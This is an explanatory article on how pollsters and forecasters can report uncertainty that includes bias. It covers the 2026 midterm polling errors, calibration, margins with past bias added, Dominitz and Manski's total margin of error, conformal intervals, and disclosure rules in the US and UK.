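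*Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) compared five polling companies in the six Senate contests rated as toss-ups. The average miss on the lead was 2.1 points for the New York Times and Siena College, 2.4 for AtlasIntel and 7.15 for Emerson, which polled only four of the contests. An unbiased poll of 1,000 people would miss the lead by 2.5 points on average through chance alone, so the two best companies show little sign of bias in these races. But every miss of more than 5 points understated the Democrat, and Democrats won all six contests. If each contest had been an independent coin toss, the same party would have won all six about 3% of the time.

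Pollsters may have created some of this shared error while trying to fix the previous one. Many companies have tried to correct for understating Trump's support in the past by weighting their samples by party or past vote. Nearly 70% of national polls did so in 2024, according to a Pew analysis that Rothschild cites. If many Trump voters then stay home, polls that assume an electorate like that of 2024 will all understate Democrats. Morris's explanation is that likely-voter models relied too much on past voting, which is also a method that many companies share.

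Forecasters worked out before the election how a shared polling error could affect the result. Morris and Marriner (2026), in *The final polls and race ratings show a late shift toward Democrats*, noted that Democrats led in seven Republican-held Senate seats, but only narrowly in four. A miss like those of 2020 or 2024 would have left the party with 50 seats, one short of a majority. In Political Wire's *The Final Forecasts* (2026), Morris estimated that Democrats would hold 54 seats if the polls erred as they had in 2018 and 2022; they won 56. Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, lists the final probabilities of a Democratic majority from several forecasts and betting markets.

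| Source | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne (Morris's forecast) | 98% | 79% |
| Silver Bulletin | 96% | 82% |
| Polymarket (betting market) | 94.5% | 76% |
| Kalshi (betting market) | 94% | 75.5% |
| *The Economist* | 92–93% | about 50% |

Decision Desk HQ was the most cautious about the House, at 84%. These forecasters had much the same polls, but Fisher (2026), in *US midterms 2026*, noted on election day that such predictions also draw, directly or indirectly, on the polls' errors in earlier elections. Part of the gap between 50% and 82% for the Senate therefore comes from their different views of how large a shared error could be and how it would spread between states.

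### Why calibration is slow to learn

A forecast is calibrated if events it gives an 80% chance happen 80% of the time. Checking this requires many separate trials, and each election provides only one trial of the error that polls share. Once the votes are counted, a campaign's thousand polls may show the size of that year's shared error very precisely, but that error is still only one draw from the distribution a forecaster needs to know.

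Other races in the same year add less evidence than they seem to. If the errors in any two of the 22 Senate races of 2026 had a correlation of 0.5, the average error across all 22 would vary as much as the average error across about two independent races. A forecaster who was right to favour Democrats in one close race would then probably look well calibrated in most of them, whereas the same choice in 2024 would have made a forecaster look badly calibrated nearly everywhere.

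Suppose an analyst knows the shared error of each past election exactly and uses those errors to estimate a standard deviation of 2 points. The table shows the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation, and what each end of that interval implies for a candidate whose polling average is 53%. It assumes the errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero.

| Past elections | Plausible standard deviation of the shared error (points) | Chance that a candidate at 53% wins |
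|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 to 4.9 | 73% to 99% |
| 15 | 1.5 to 3.1 | 83% to 98% |
| 50 | 1.7 to 2.5 | 89% to 96% |

There are fifteen national elections, presidential and midterm, from 1998 to 2026. These are too few to distinguish a forecast of 83% from one of 98%, a gap about as wide as that between the least and most confident forecasts for the House in 2026. Fifty elections would take a century, and by then the early ones would be little help in judging current polling methods.

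Judging forecasters by their results is just as slow. If events that a forecaster rates at 80% happen 65% of the time, it takes about 39 such events for the 15-point gap to exceed the usual margin of error. At one national election every two years, that is 78 years. Ranking forecasters after a single election mostly favors the boldest, because whoever gave the winner the highest chance comes first, whether or not that confidence was justified. Morris cautions that a miss of a couple of points could easily be noise, and that it takes many elections to tell noise from bias.

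## How to report the uncertainty of a poll or a forecast

Pollsters cannot tell from a poll's answers how large its bias is, so they need outside information to calculate an interval that allows for it. They can use the errors of earlier polls, or a limit on how much people who refused to answer could differ from people who answered. Statisticians have several methods for calculating a margin of error from this information, and for the same poll the results range from about 5 points to nearly 50. None of these margins shrinks to zero as more people answer.

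### Adding past errors to the margin

The simplest method treats bias as a second source of chance error. The pollster estimates from earlier elections how much the biases of polls have varied, and adds that variance to the sampling variance. If s is the standard deviation of past biases,

margin = 1.96 × √(standard error² + s²)

The table gives the result for a race near 50% when s is 2 points.

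| Respondents | Usual margin (points) | Margin with past bias added (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 | 10.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.3 | 3.9 |

The margin cannot fall below 3.9 points, which is 1.96 × 2. The same formula works for a polling average if s measures only the error that the polls share and the standard error covers all other error. The margin for the average of 20 polls in the earlier example is then 4.0 points instead of 0.7.

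These intervals have 95% coverage averaged over many elections, but their coverage in any one election depends on the poll's bias. For a poll of 10,000, the interval practically always contains the truth if the bias is 1 point, but about 3% of the time if it is 5 points. Nobody knows the bias before the vote, so the method can only provide 95% coverage on average.

The estimate of s is uncertain. The earlier calculation showed that fifteen national elections are compatible with any value from 1.5 to 3.1 points, which puts the margin for a poll of 1,000 anywhere from 4.3 to 6.8 points. A forecaster can allow for part of this uncertainty by replacing 1.96 with the multiplier from Student's t distribution, which statisticians use when they estimate a standard deviation from few observations. The multiplier is 2.13 with 15 past errors and 2.57 with five.

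The formula also assumes that biases follow a bell curve, but large misses are more common than a bell curve predicts. In the 10,443 American polls that Morris compared with results, the theoretical margin of error on the lead was about 7 points, and 23% of polls missed by more. If those misses followed a bell curve, 5% of polls would have missed by more than about 11 points, but 5% actually missed by more than about 13. Some of the difference arises because the collection mixes small polls with large ones and presidential races with House races.

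The British Polling Council, an association of companies that publish polls, looked at the final polls of every general election since 2001. It found that 90% of the estimates of a party's share were within 4 points of the result and two thirds were within 2. Its members must now publish those odds with their estimates of voting intention. The council adopted the rule after an inquiry into the errors in the 2015 election polls, hoping to discourage journalists from reporting small changes in a party's support as real. The inquiry had asked for a more specific measure, an interval for each party.

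A single statement of uncertainty for all parties and sample sizes is easy to understand, and a pollster can't make it look better by interviewing more people. But it averages over parties whose errors differ. In July 2024 Labour won just under 35% of the vote in Great Britain, while four of the final polls listed in the British Polling Council's *The performance of the polls in the 2024 general election* put the party between 38% and 41%. All four were more than 3 points too high, and one was more than 6. For parties other than Labour and the Conservatives, the average error was within 2 points. Speakers at a British Polling Council event in 2025 called the overestimate of Labour the largest since 1979 and part of a long pattern. Given that pattern, readers would have been better served by a wider interval for Labour, extending further below the poll's figure than above it, and a narrower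 one for the small parties.

Probabilities of winning need the same correction. Samohyl (2020), in *Sample size and uncertainty when predicting with polls*, recommends reporting them instead of confidence intervals, and simulates 100,000 elections from a poll that shows one candidate ahead by 49% to 43%. The leader wins 93.8% of the simulated elections if the poll had 600 respondents and 99.9% if it had 2,400. The simulation includes only sampling error. Adding a bias with a standard deviation s of 2 points in each candidate's share, or 4 points in the lead, lowers these probabilities to about 86% and 91%. With that bias, the probability would not exceed 93% even with unlimited respondents. A forecaster who thinks s could be anywhere from 1.5 to 3.1 points would report a chance between 82% and 95% for the poll of 2,400.

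### The total margin of error

Dominitz and Manski do not use past elections at all. They ask how wrong a poll could be, given only its response rate and sample size. Let a be the share of people who would answer if the pollster contacted them, and S the candidate's support among those people. Her true support is then

a × S + (1 − a) × support among those who would not answer

An unlimited number of interviews would reveal a and S but nothing about the last term, which could be anything from 0% to 100%. So her true support lies somewhere between a × S and a × S + (1 − a), a range of width 1 − a. The estimate with the smallest possible worst error is the midpoint of the range. In a real poll the pollster replaces S with m, the candidate's share among the respondents, and the midpoint becomes

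estimate = a × m + ½(1 − a)

This estimate can be wrong in two ways. Its bias is at most half the width of the range, ½(1 − a). Its variance is a² × S(1 − S)/n, which is largest when S is one half and then equals a²/(4n). The opinions of people who answer put no limit on the opinions of people who don't, so the largest bias and the largest variance can occur together. The square root of the largest possible mean squared error is therefore

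total margin of error = ½ × √(a²/n + (1 − a)²)

One example is a national poll that the New York Times and Siena College ran between 28 June and 2 July 2024. Interviewers placed more than 190,000 calls to over 113,000 voters and completed 1,532 interviews, a response rate of 1.4%. Donald Trump had 49% and Joe Biden 41%, so Trump had 54.4% of the respondents who chose one of the two. The published margin of error was 2.8 points, which included a design effect of 1.22.

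With a = 0.014, the midpoint estimate is 0.014 × 54.4 + 0.5 × 98.6 = 50.1%, and the total margin of error is 49.3 points. The sampling term adds less than 0.02 points, so a poll of a million people with the same response rate would also have a total margin of 49.3. The estimate barely depends on the answers. Trump's lead shrinks from 8.8 points to 0.1, and any poll with a response rate this low would give an estimate of about 50%.

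Even a high response rate can leave a large total margin of error. The Current Population Survey, which the US government uses to measure unemployment, had a response rate of 67.1% in July 2025. If nothing were known about the households that didn't respond, its total margin of error for a yes-or-no question would be about 16 points.

To get a narrower margin, the pollster has to assume something about the people who did not answer, such as a limit on their support for the candidate. About two thirds of registered voters identify with a party, and they split almost evenly, so Dominitz and Manski suggest that Trump's support among non-respondents was probably between 30% and 70%. The second term of the formula is then multiplied by 0.4, the width of that range, and the total margin falls from 49.3 to 19.7 points. The party figures come from a Pew survey with a cumulative response rate of 4%,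 so the limit itself relies on a poll.

Another option is to assume a limit on how much respondents and non-respondents differ. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggested that supporters of a trailing candidate may be less willing to answer, so suppose Trump's support was 0 to 10 points lower among non-respondents than among respondents. The range for his true support is then only about 10 points wide, with a midpoint of 49.5% and a total margin of 5.1 points.

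Who is ahead depends on the direction in which non-respondents are assumed to differ. If they could differ by up to 5 points either way, the margin would still be 5.1 points, but the estimate from the same 1,532 interviews would return to 54.4%. When the limits are symmetric within each demographic group, the method gives the ordinary weighted estimate, so a pollster could keep the usual headline figure and change only its margin.

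The total margin of error is a root mean squared error, without the 1.96 multiplier that turns a standard error into a 95% margin. In the worst case allowed by the 10-point range, the bias is 4.9 points and an interval of ±5.1 points contains the truth only about 55% of the time. Dominitz and Manski note that a pollster could multiply the total margin of error by 1.96 too, which would widen the interval to ±10 points and raise its coverage to nearly 100%. A more exact margin is the largest possible bias plus 1.645 standard errors, here ±7.0 points. When the bias is at its limit, almost all the misses fall on one side, and 1.645 standard errors leave 5% there. Coverage is then at least 95% for any bias within the limits.

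### Ranges and tipping points

Instead of one margin, a pollster can publish a table of what the result would be under different amounts of bias, which Meng's framework expresses as data defect correlations. The table does this for a poll of 1,000 people in Pennsylvania, where about 7 million people voted in 2024. The last column is the usual margin for a simple random sample of the effective size.

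| Size of the correlation | Bias (points) | Effective sample size | Margin from the effective size (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 3.1 |
| 0.00025 | 1.0 | 690 | 3.7 |
| 0.0005 | 2.1 | 360 | 5.2 |
| 0.001 | 4.2 | 125 | 8.8 |

It is hard to choose which correlations to list. The correlations for Trump voters in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* come from a survey of about 60,000 people, so they don't carry over to a poll of 1,000. An analyst who uses that survey should take the bias in percentage points and convert it into a correlation for the new sample size. The correlation then adds little, and a list of biases in points would be easier to read.

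An effective sample size is even easier to understand, because readers need no formula for "We interviewed 1,000 people, and the result is about as accurate as a random sample of 360." Pollsters need a separate figure for each question, because people's willingness to answer may be related to their vote but not to their view of a local bridge. Pollsters also have to say that the figure includes bias, since many use "effective sample size" for a figure that reflects only the noise from weighting. An effective sample size doesn't show the direction of the bias, so Isakov and Kuriwaki, who had reason to think the 2020 polls would again understate Trump's support, published shifted estimates for each state instead.

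A tipping point is the amount of bias that would change the conclusion. In a hypothetical poll from Dominitz and Manski, 1,000 people respond, the response rate is 2%, and one candidate leads by 54% to 46%. If the total margin uses the usual multiplier of 1.96, the interval reaches 50% once we allow non-respondents to differ from respondents by up to 1.3 points in either direction. Pollsters can also find a tipping point for how undecided voters split. In Samohyl's poll of 600 people, 8% were undecided, and the leader's chance of winning fell below one half only when about seven eighths of them voted for her opponent.

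*Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights* (2022) applies the idea to weighting, using two ABC News/Washington Post polls from 2020. After weighting, Biden led by 4.6 points in Michigan and trailed by 0.4 in North Carolina. To erase the Michigan lead, errors in the weights would have to explain 11% of the variation both in people's votes and in the ideal weights, which would remove all the bias. In North Carolina, 1% would be enough to erase the gap. Whether 11% is plausible is a judgement about what the pollster failed to weight for. A tipping point shows readers which leads are fragile, but not how likely the weights are to be that wrong.

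### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction builds an interval directly from past errors, without a bell curve or a standard deviation. Suppose a forecaster has the errors from 19 earlier races and expects the next one to be of the same kind. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank by size among all 20, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest. An interval that extends as far as the largest of the 19 past errors on each side of the forecast therefore contains the result at least 95% of the time. With 99 past errors, the forecaster uses the 95th smallest. Huge past misses widen the interval, and a forecast that is always off by 3 points gets an interval that extends at least 3 points each way.

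The guarantee requires the past and new errors to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probabilities. Races from one year don't meet this condition when the forecast is for another year, because races in the same year share an error. If the forecaster uses only one error for each national election since 1998, there are 15 errors, and even a margin of error as large as the largest miss guarantees at most 15/16, or 94%, coverage. Guaranteeing 95% coverage takes at least 19 elections.

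To get around the shortage, Zheng and colleagues fitted their model for the 2024 forecast to 2020 data and used the separate polls of 2016 to measure its errors, comparing each state only with states of the same political leaning. They give three reasons for treating 2016 and 2024 as exchangeable: in both years Trump was the Republican candidate, a Democrat held the presidency, and the polls and media were too confident of a Democratic victory. Nobody could have known that the third reason held for 2024 until the votes were counted.

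Their proof also requires that each 2016 pollster's sample represented all the voters in the state. They replaced the true figure for each pollster's population with the poll's published result, which left nonresponse bias out of the calculation. To see how much this matters, they drew possible biases at random from the range observed in 2016, removed them from the polls and repeated the calculation 200 times. The estimated chance of a wrong call generally fell in the swing states and rose in the Democratic ones.

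Before that adjustment, the estimated chance was below 5% in Florida, Ohio and New Hampshire, 34% in Wisconsin, and 49.4% in six other states, including Michigan, which Trump won by about 1.4 points, and Arizona, which he won by 5.5. All six calls were right, but their estimated uncertainty was about that of a coin toss, and among these six the method did not distinguish a very close race from a fairly clear one.

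Researchers are trying to relax the condition. An appendix to *Group Permutation Testing in Linear Model* (2026) describes a version for data that are not exchangeable. Its guarantee weakens by an amount that depends on how far the data are from exchangeable, with no loss when they are exchangeable. *Predicting Current Outcomes From Historical Survey Data With Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2026) develops weighted intervals, which count past cases more when they resemble current ones. Weights can allow for differences that an analyst can measure, such as an older electorate, but a change in which side's voters refuse to answer isn't visible until the count.

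### How much to assume

Dominitz and Manski object to learning a variance from past polls because it treats each poll as a random draw from an imaginary population of polls, an idea they call controversial. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025), which is largely about missing data, repeats what Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility, that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. They apply it to statisticians who put a probability distribution on the opinions of non-respondents, since there is commonly little basis for choosing one.

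The objection has force, but past elections do give some evidence about non-respondents. If nothing else went wrong, a poll with a 1.4% response rate that misses by 3 points implies a difference of about 3 points between those who answer and those who don't. The 4,221 polls that Shirani-Mehr and colleagues studied had a root mean squared error of 3.5 points. If differences of 40 or 50 points were realistic, many of those polls would have missed by tens of points. A margin of 49.3 points correctly describes what can be proved from one poll alone, but it is almost useless for judging how far off the poll is.

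A pollster can also combine the two approaches. Taking a limit from the record, say a difference of at most 4 points either way, gives a total margin of error of 4.1 points for the New York Times/Siena poll. Because the assumption is stated, a critic can dispute the 4-point limit.

The next election may not be like past ones. The shared error in 2026 was of ordinary size but in a new direction. This is a reason to use the spread of past errors, and to be more cautious about using their average.

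No election or census ever settles some questions, such as support for a new tax, so analysts have no record of past errors on them. They could borrow the variance from election polls, but people's reasons for refusing political polls may have little or a lot to do with taxes. Limits on non-respondents and tipping points are better tools for these questions because they show readers what is being assumed where evidence is missing.

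### What pollsters and newsrooms have to disclose

In the United States, the main professional rules are in AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026). For a probability sample, where everyone on a list has a known chance of selection, pollsters must publish the sampling error and say whether it allows for the design effect. For samples of volunteers, they may give a measure of precision only if they define it and describe the model behind it, how they checked the model's assumptions and how they calculated the measure. Otherwise they must say that they give no measure of precision and explain how that may affect conclusions. AAPOR's *TI Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026), a checklist for its Transparency Initiative, also covers sampling error and the design effect.

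The code's one sentence on all other error requires researchers to include a general statement acknowledging the unmeasured error in every kind of opinion research. Researchers don't have to publish the figures needed to calculate a response rate with the results, only provide them within 30 days of a request, although the total margin of error can't be calculated without them. A new rule prevents the most extreme way of shrinking a margin by requiring pollsters to report the number of human responses and forbidding them to call AI-generated data a poll.

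The British rules require more disclosure about total error. The British Polling Council's *Overview Of The Rules Of Disclosure* requires a company to put the statement about 4 points and 2 points on its website within two working days of publishing a voting poll, or to supply it on request. A company that models individual constituencies must also give each serious party's chance of winning the seat or its estimated vote share. The rule does not specify what the chance of winning must account for, so it can leave out bias just as a margin can.

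News organisations mostly ask for the margin of sampling error. *For Newsrooms* (2018), a repost of Associated Press guidance from that year, says that stories about a random-sample poll must give the margin, and warns that sampling is not the only source of error. More recent Associated Press advice, in the American Press Institute's *How to report on polls and surveys*, tells reporters never to make a pre-election poll the headline, the lead or the only subject of a story. The Australian Press Council only encourages publications to include the margin. ABC News requires a full account of the method, the questionnaire and the complete results, and in nearly all cases a probability sample.

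These rules can conflict. Ballotpedia (2025), an online encyclopedia of American politics, covers a poll only if it discloses a margin of error, and accepts polls of volunteers if they are weighted. A company that polls volunteers therefore has a reason to publish a margin of error, which AAPOR allows for such polls only with a detailed justification.

Readers may not notice a poll's limitations even when the pollster discloses them. In May 2024, the New York Times reported its battleground-state polls under a headline about Trump leading in five key states. It mentioned near the end that about 1% of the voters called had answered, but didn't comment on what that might mean.

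### One poll reported in each way

The table reports the July 2024 national New York Times/Siena poll by each method. It gives Trump's share of the vote for the two main candidates, and the margin of error the same poll would have had with 15,320 respondents instead of 1,532. All figures are in percentage points.

| Method | Result for Trump | Margin with ten times as many respondents |
|---|---|---|
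| Published sampling margin | 54.4 ± 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Past bias added (standard deviation 2 points) | 54.4 ± 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Bias of up to 4 points, plus 1.645 standard errors | 54.4 ± 6.3 | 4.7 |
| 95th-percentile error of past polls | 54.4 ± 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Total margin, non-respondents within 5 points either way | 54.4 ± 5.1 | 4.9 |
| Total margin, non-respondents 0 to 10 points less for Trump | 49.5 ± 5.1 | 4.9 |
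| Total margin, non-respondents between 30% and 70% for Trump | 50.1 ± 19.7 | 19.7 |
| Total margin, nothing known about non-respondents | 50.1 ± 49.3 | 49.3 |

In an electorate of 155 million, a bias of 4 points in this poll corresponds to a data defect correlation of 0.00025. The row for past polls uses Morris's figure of 13 points on the lead, halved to apply to one candidate's share. That row would give a conformal interval if the new poll were exchangeable with his 10,443 polls. The four rows for the total margin leave out the multiplier of 1.96, so they are not 95% intervals.

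After allowing for the bias seen in past polls, the 1,532 interviews have an effective sample size of about 417, and the chance that Trump was ahead at the time falls from 99.9% to 96%. He was still very likely ahead, so including bias in the margin doesn't always change the conclusion. But in the row where Trump's voters are more willing to answer, he is narrowly behind.

These figures can't be checked against a result, because Biden left the race on 21 July and the contest in the poll never took place. If it had, all the margins in the table, except perhaps the widest, would have been too narrow as forecasts for November, because the poll measured opinion in early July and the record of past errors comes mostly from polls taken much closer to the vote.

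### More respondents or better recruitment

The methods agree fairly well on how to spend money. For a poll of 1,000 people with a 2-point bias, an unlimited number of extra interviews of the same kind would cut the mean squared error from 6.5 to 4. Reducing the bias from 2 points to 1.2 would cut it by about as much with no extra interviews.

The larger a poll already is, the less doubling its sample helps compared with reducing its bias. Doubling a poll of 1,000 people helps as much as cutting its bias by 17%, while doubling a poll of 10,000 helps only as much as cutting its bias by 1.6%.

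Better recruitment costs more per interview, though, and a small budget may not stretch to it. Suppose that repeated calls, letters and payments make each interview cost four times as much and reduce the bias from 2 points to 1. A pollster who could afford 1,000 ordinary interviews would get only 250 of the better ones, and the root mean squared error would rise from 2.5 points to 3.3. With money for 10,000 ordinary interviews, the pollster could buy 2,500 better ones, and the error would fall from 2.1 points to 1.4. In general, if better interviews cost k times as much and reduce the bias from b to c points, they are the better purchase once the budget would cover more than

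2,500 × (k − 1) / (b² − c²)

ordinary interviews. In the example that is 2,500. If better interviews cost only twice as much, it is about 830, fewer than most published polls have.

The usual margin gives a pollster the opposite incentive. The poll with 2,500 careful interviews has a published margin of 2.0 points and the poll with 10,000 ordinary interviews has a margin of 1.0, so the less accurate poll looks twice as precise. Adding past bias doesn't fix this unless s is specific to the method, and a company that has just improved its recruitment has no record of errors with the new method to show the improvement.

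Dominitz and Manski's formula also favors better recruitment, but small improvements in the response rate barely reduce the total margin. If support among non-respondents is assumed to lie between 30% and 70%, a higher response rate lowers the margin in any poll of more than six people, but doubling the rate from 1.4% to 2.8% lowers it only from 19.7 to 19.4 points. Narrowing the assumed range to between 40% and 60% would halve the margin. By this method, money is therefore best spent on evidence about the people who don't answer, such as a follow-up study of refusals or administrative records that include them. Dominitz and Manski write that more respondents at the same response rate do not solve the problem. If a pollster knew that non-respondents thought like respondents, only the number of interviews would matter.

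Making better use of existing interviews can also be cheaper than conducting new ones. In *All polls are models now*, Morris (2026) took one company's interviews for a Wisconsin primary that the polls had badly misjudged and weighted them to match the people who vote in August primaries, according to voter records. The error on the margin fell from about 24 points in the raw data to about 10. He did this after the result was known, and 10 points is still a large miss.

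Another round of polls may do little to reduce a forecast's uncertainty. *Variance Deltas for Visualizing and Explaining Posterior Uncertainty* (2026) adds 18 hypothetical polls to a Wisconsin forecast, all taken by the state's most frequent pollster one week before the election. On the paper's measure, about nine tenths of the uncertainty about the result would remain. Even if the forecaster knew the state's exact opinion on that day, at least a third would remain, because voters can change their minds in the last week. Polls without a shared error could have removed up to the difference between these two amounts.
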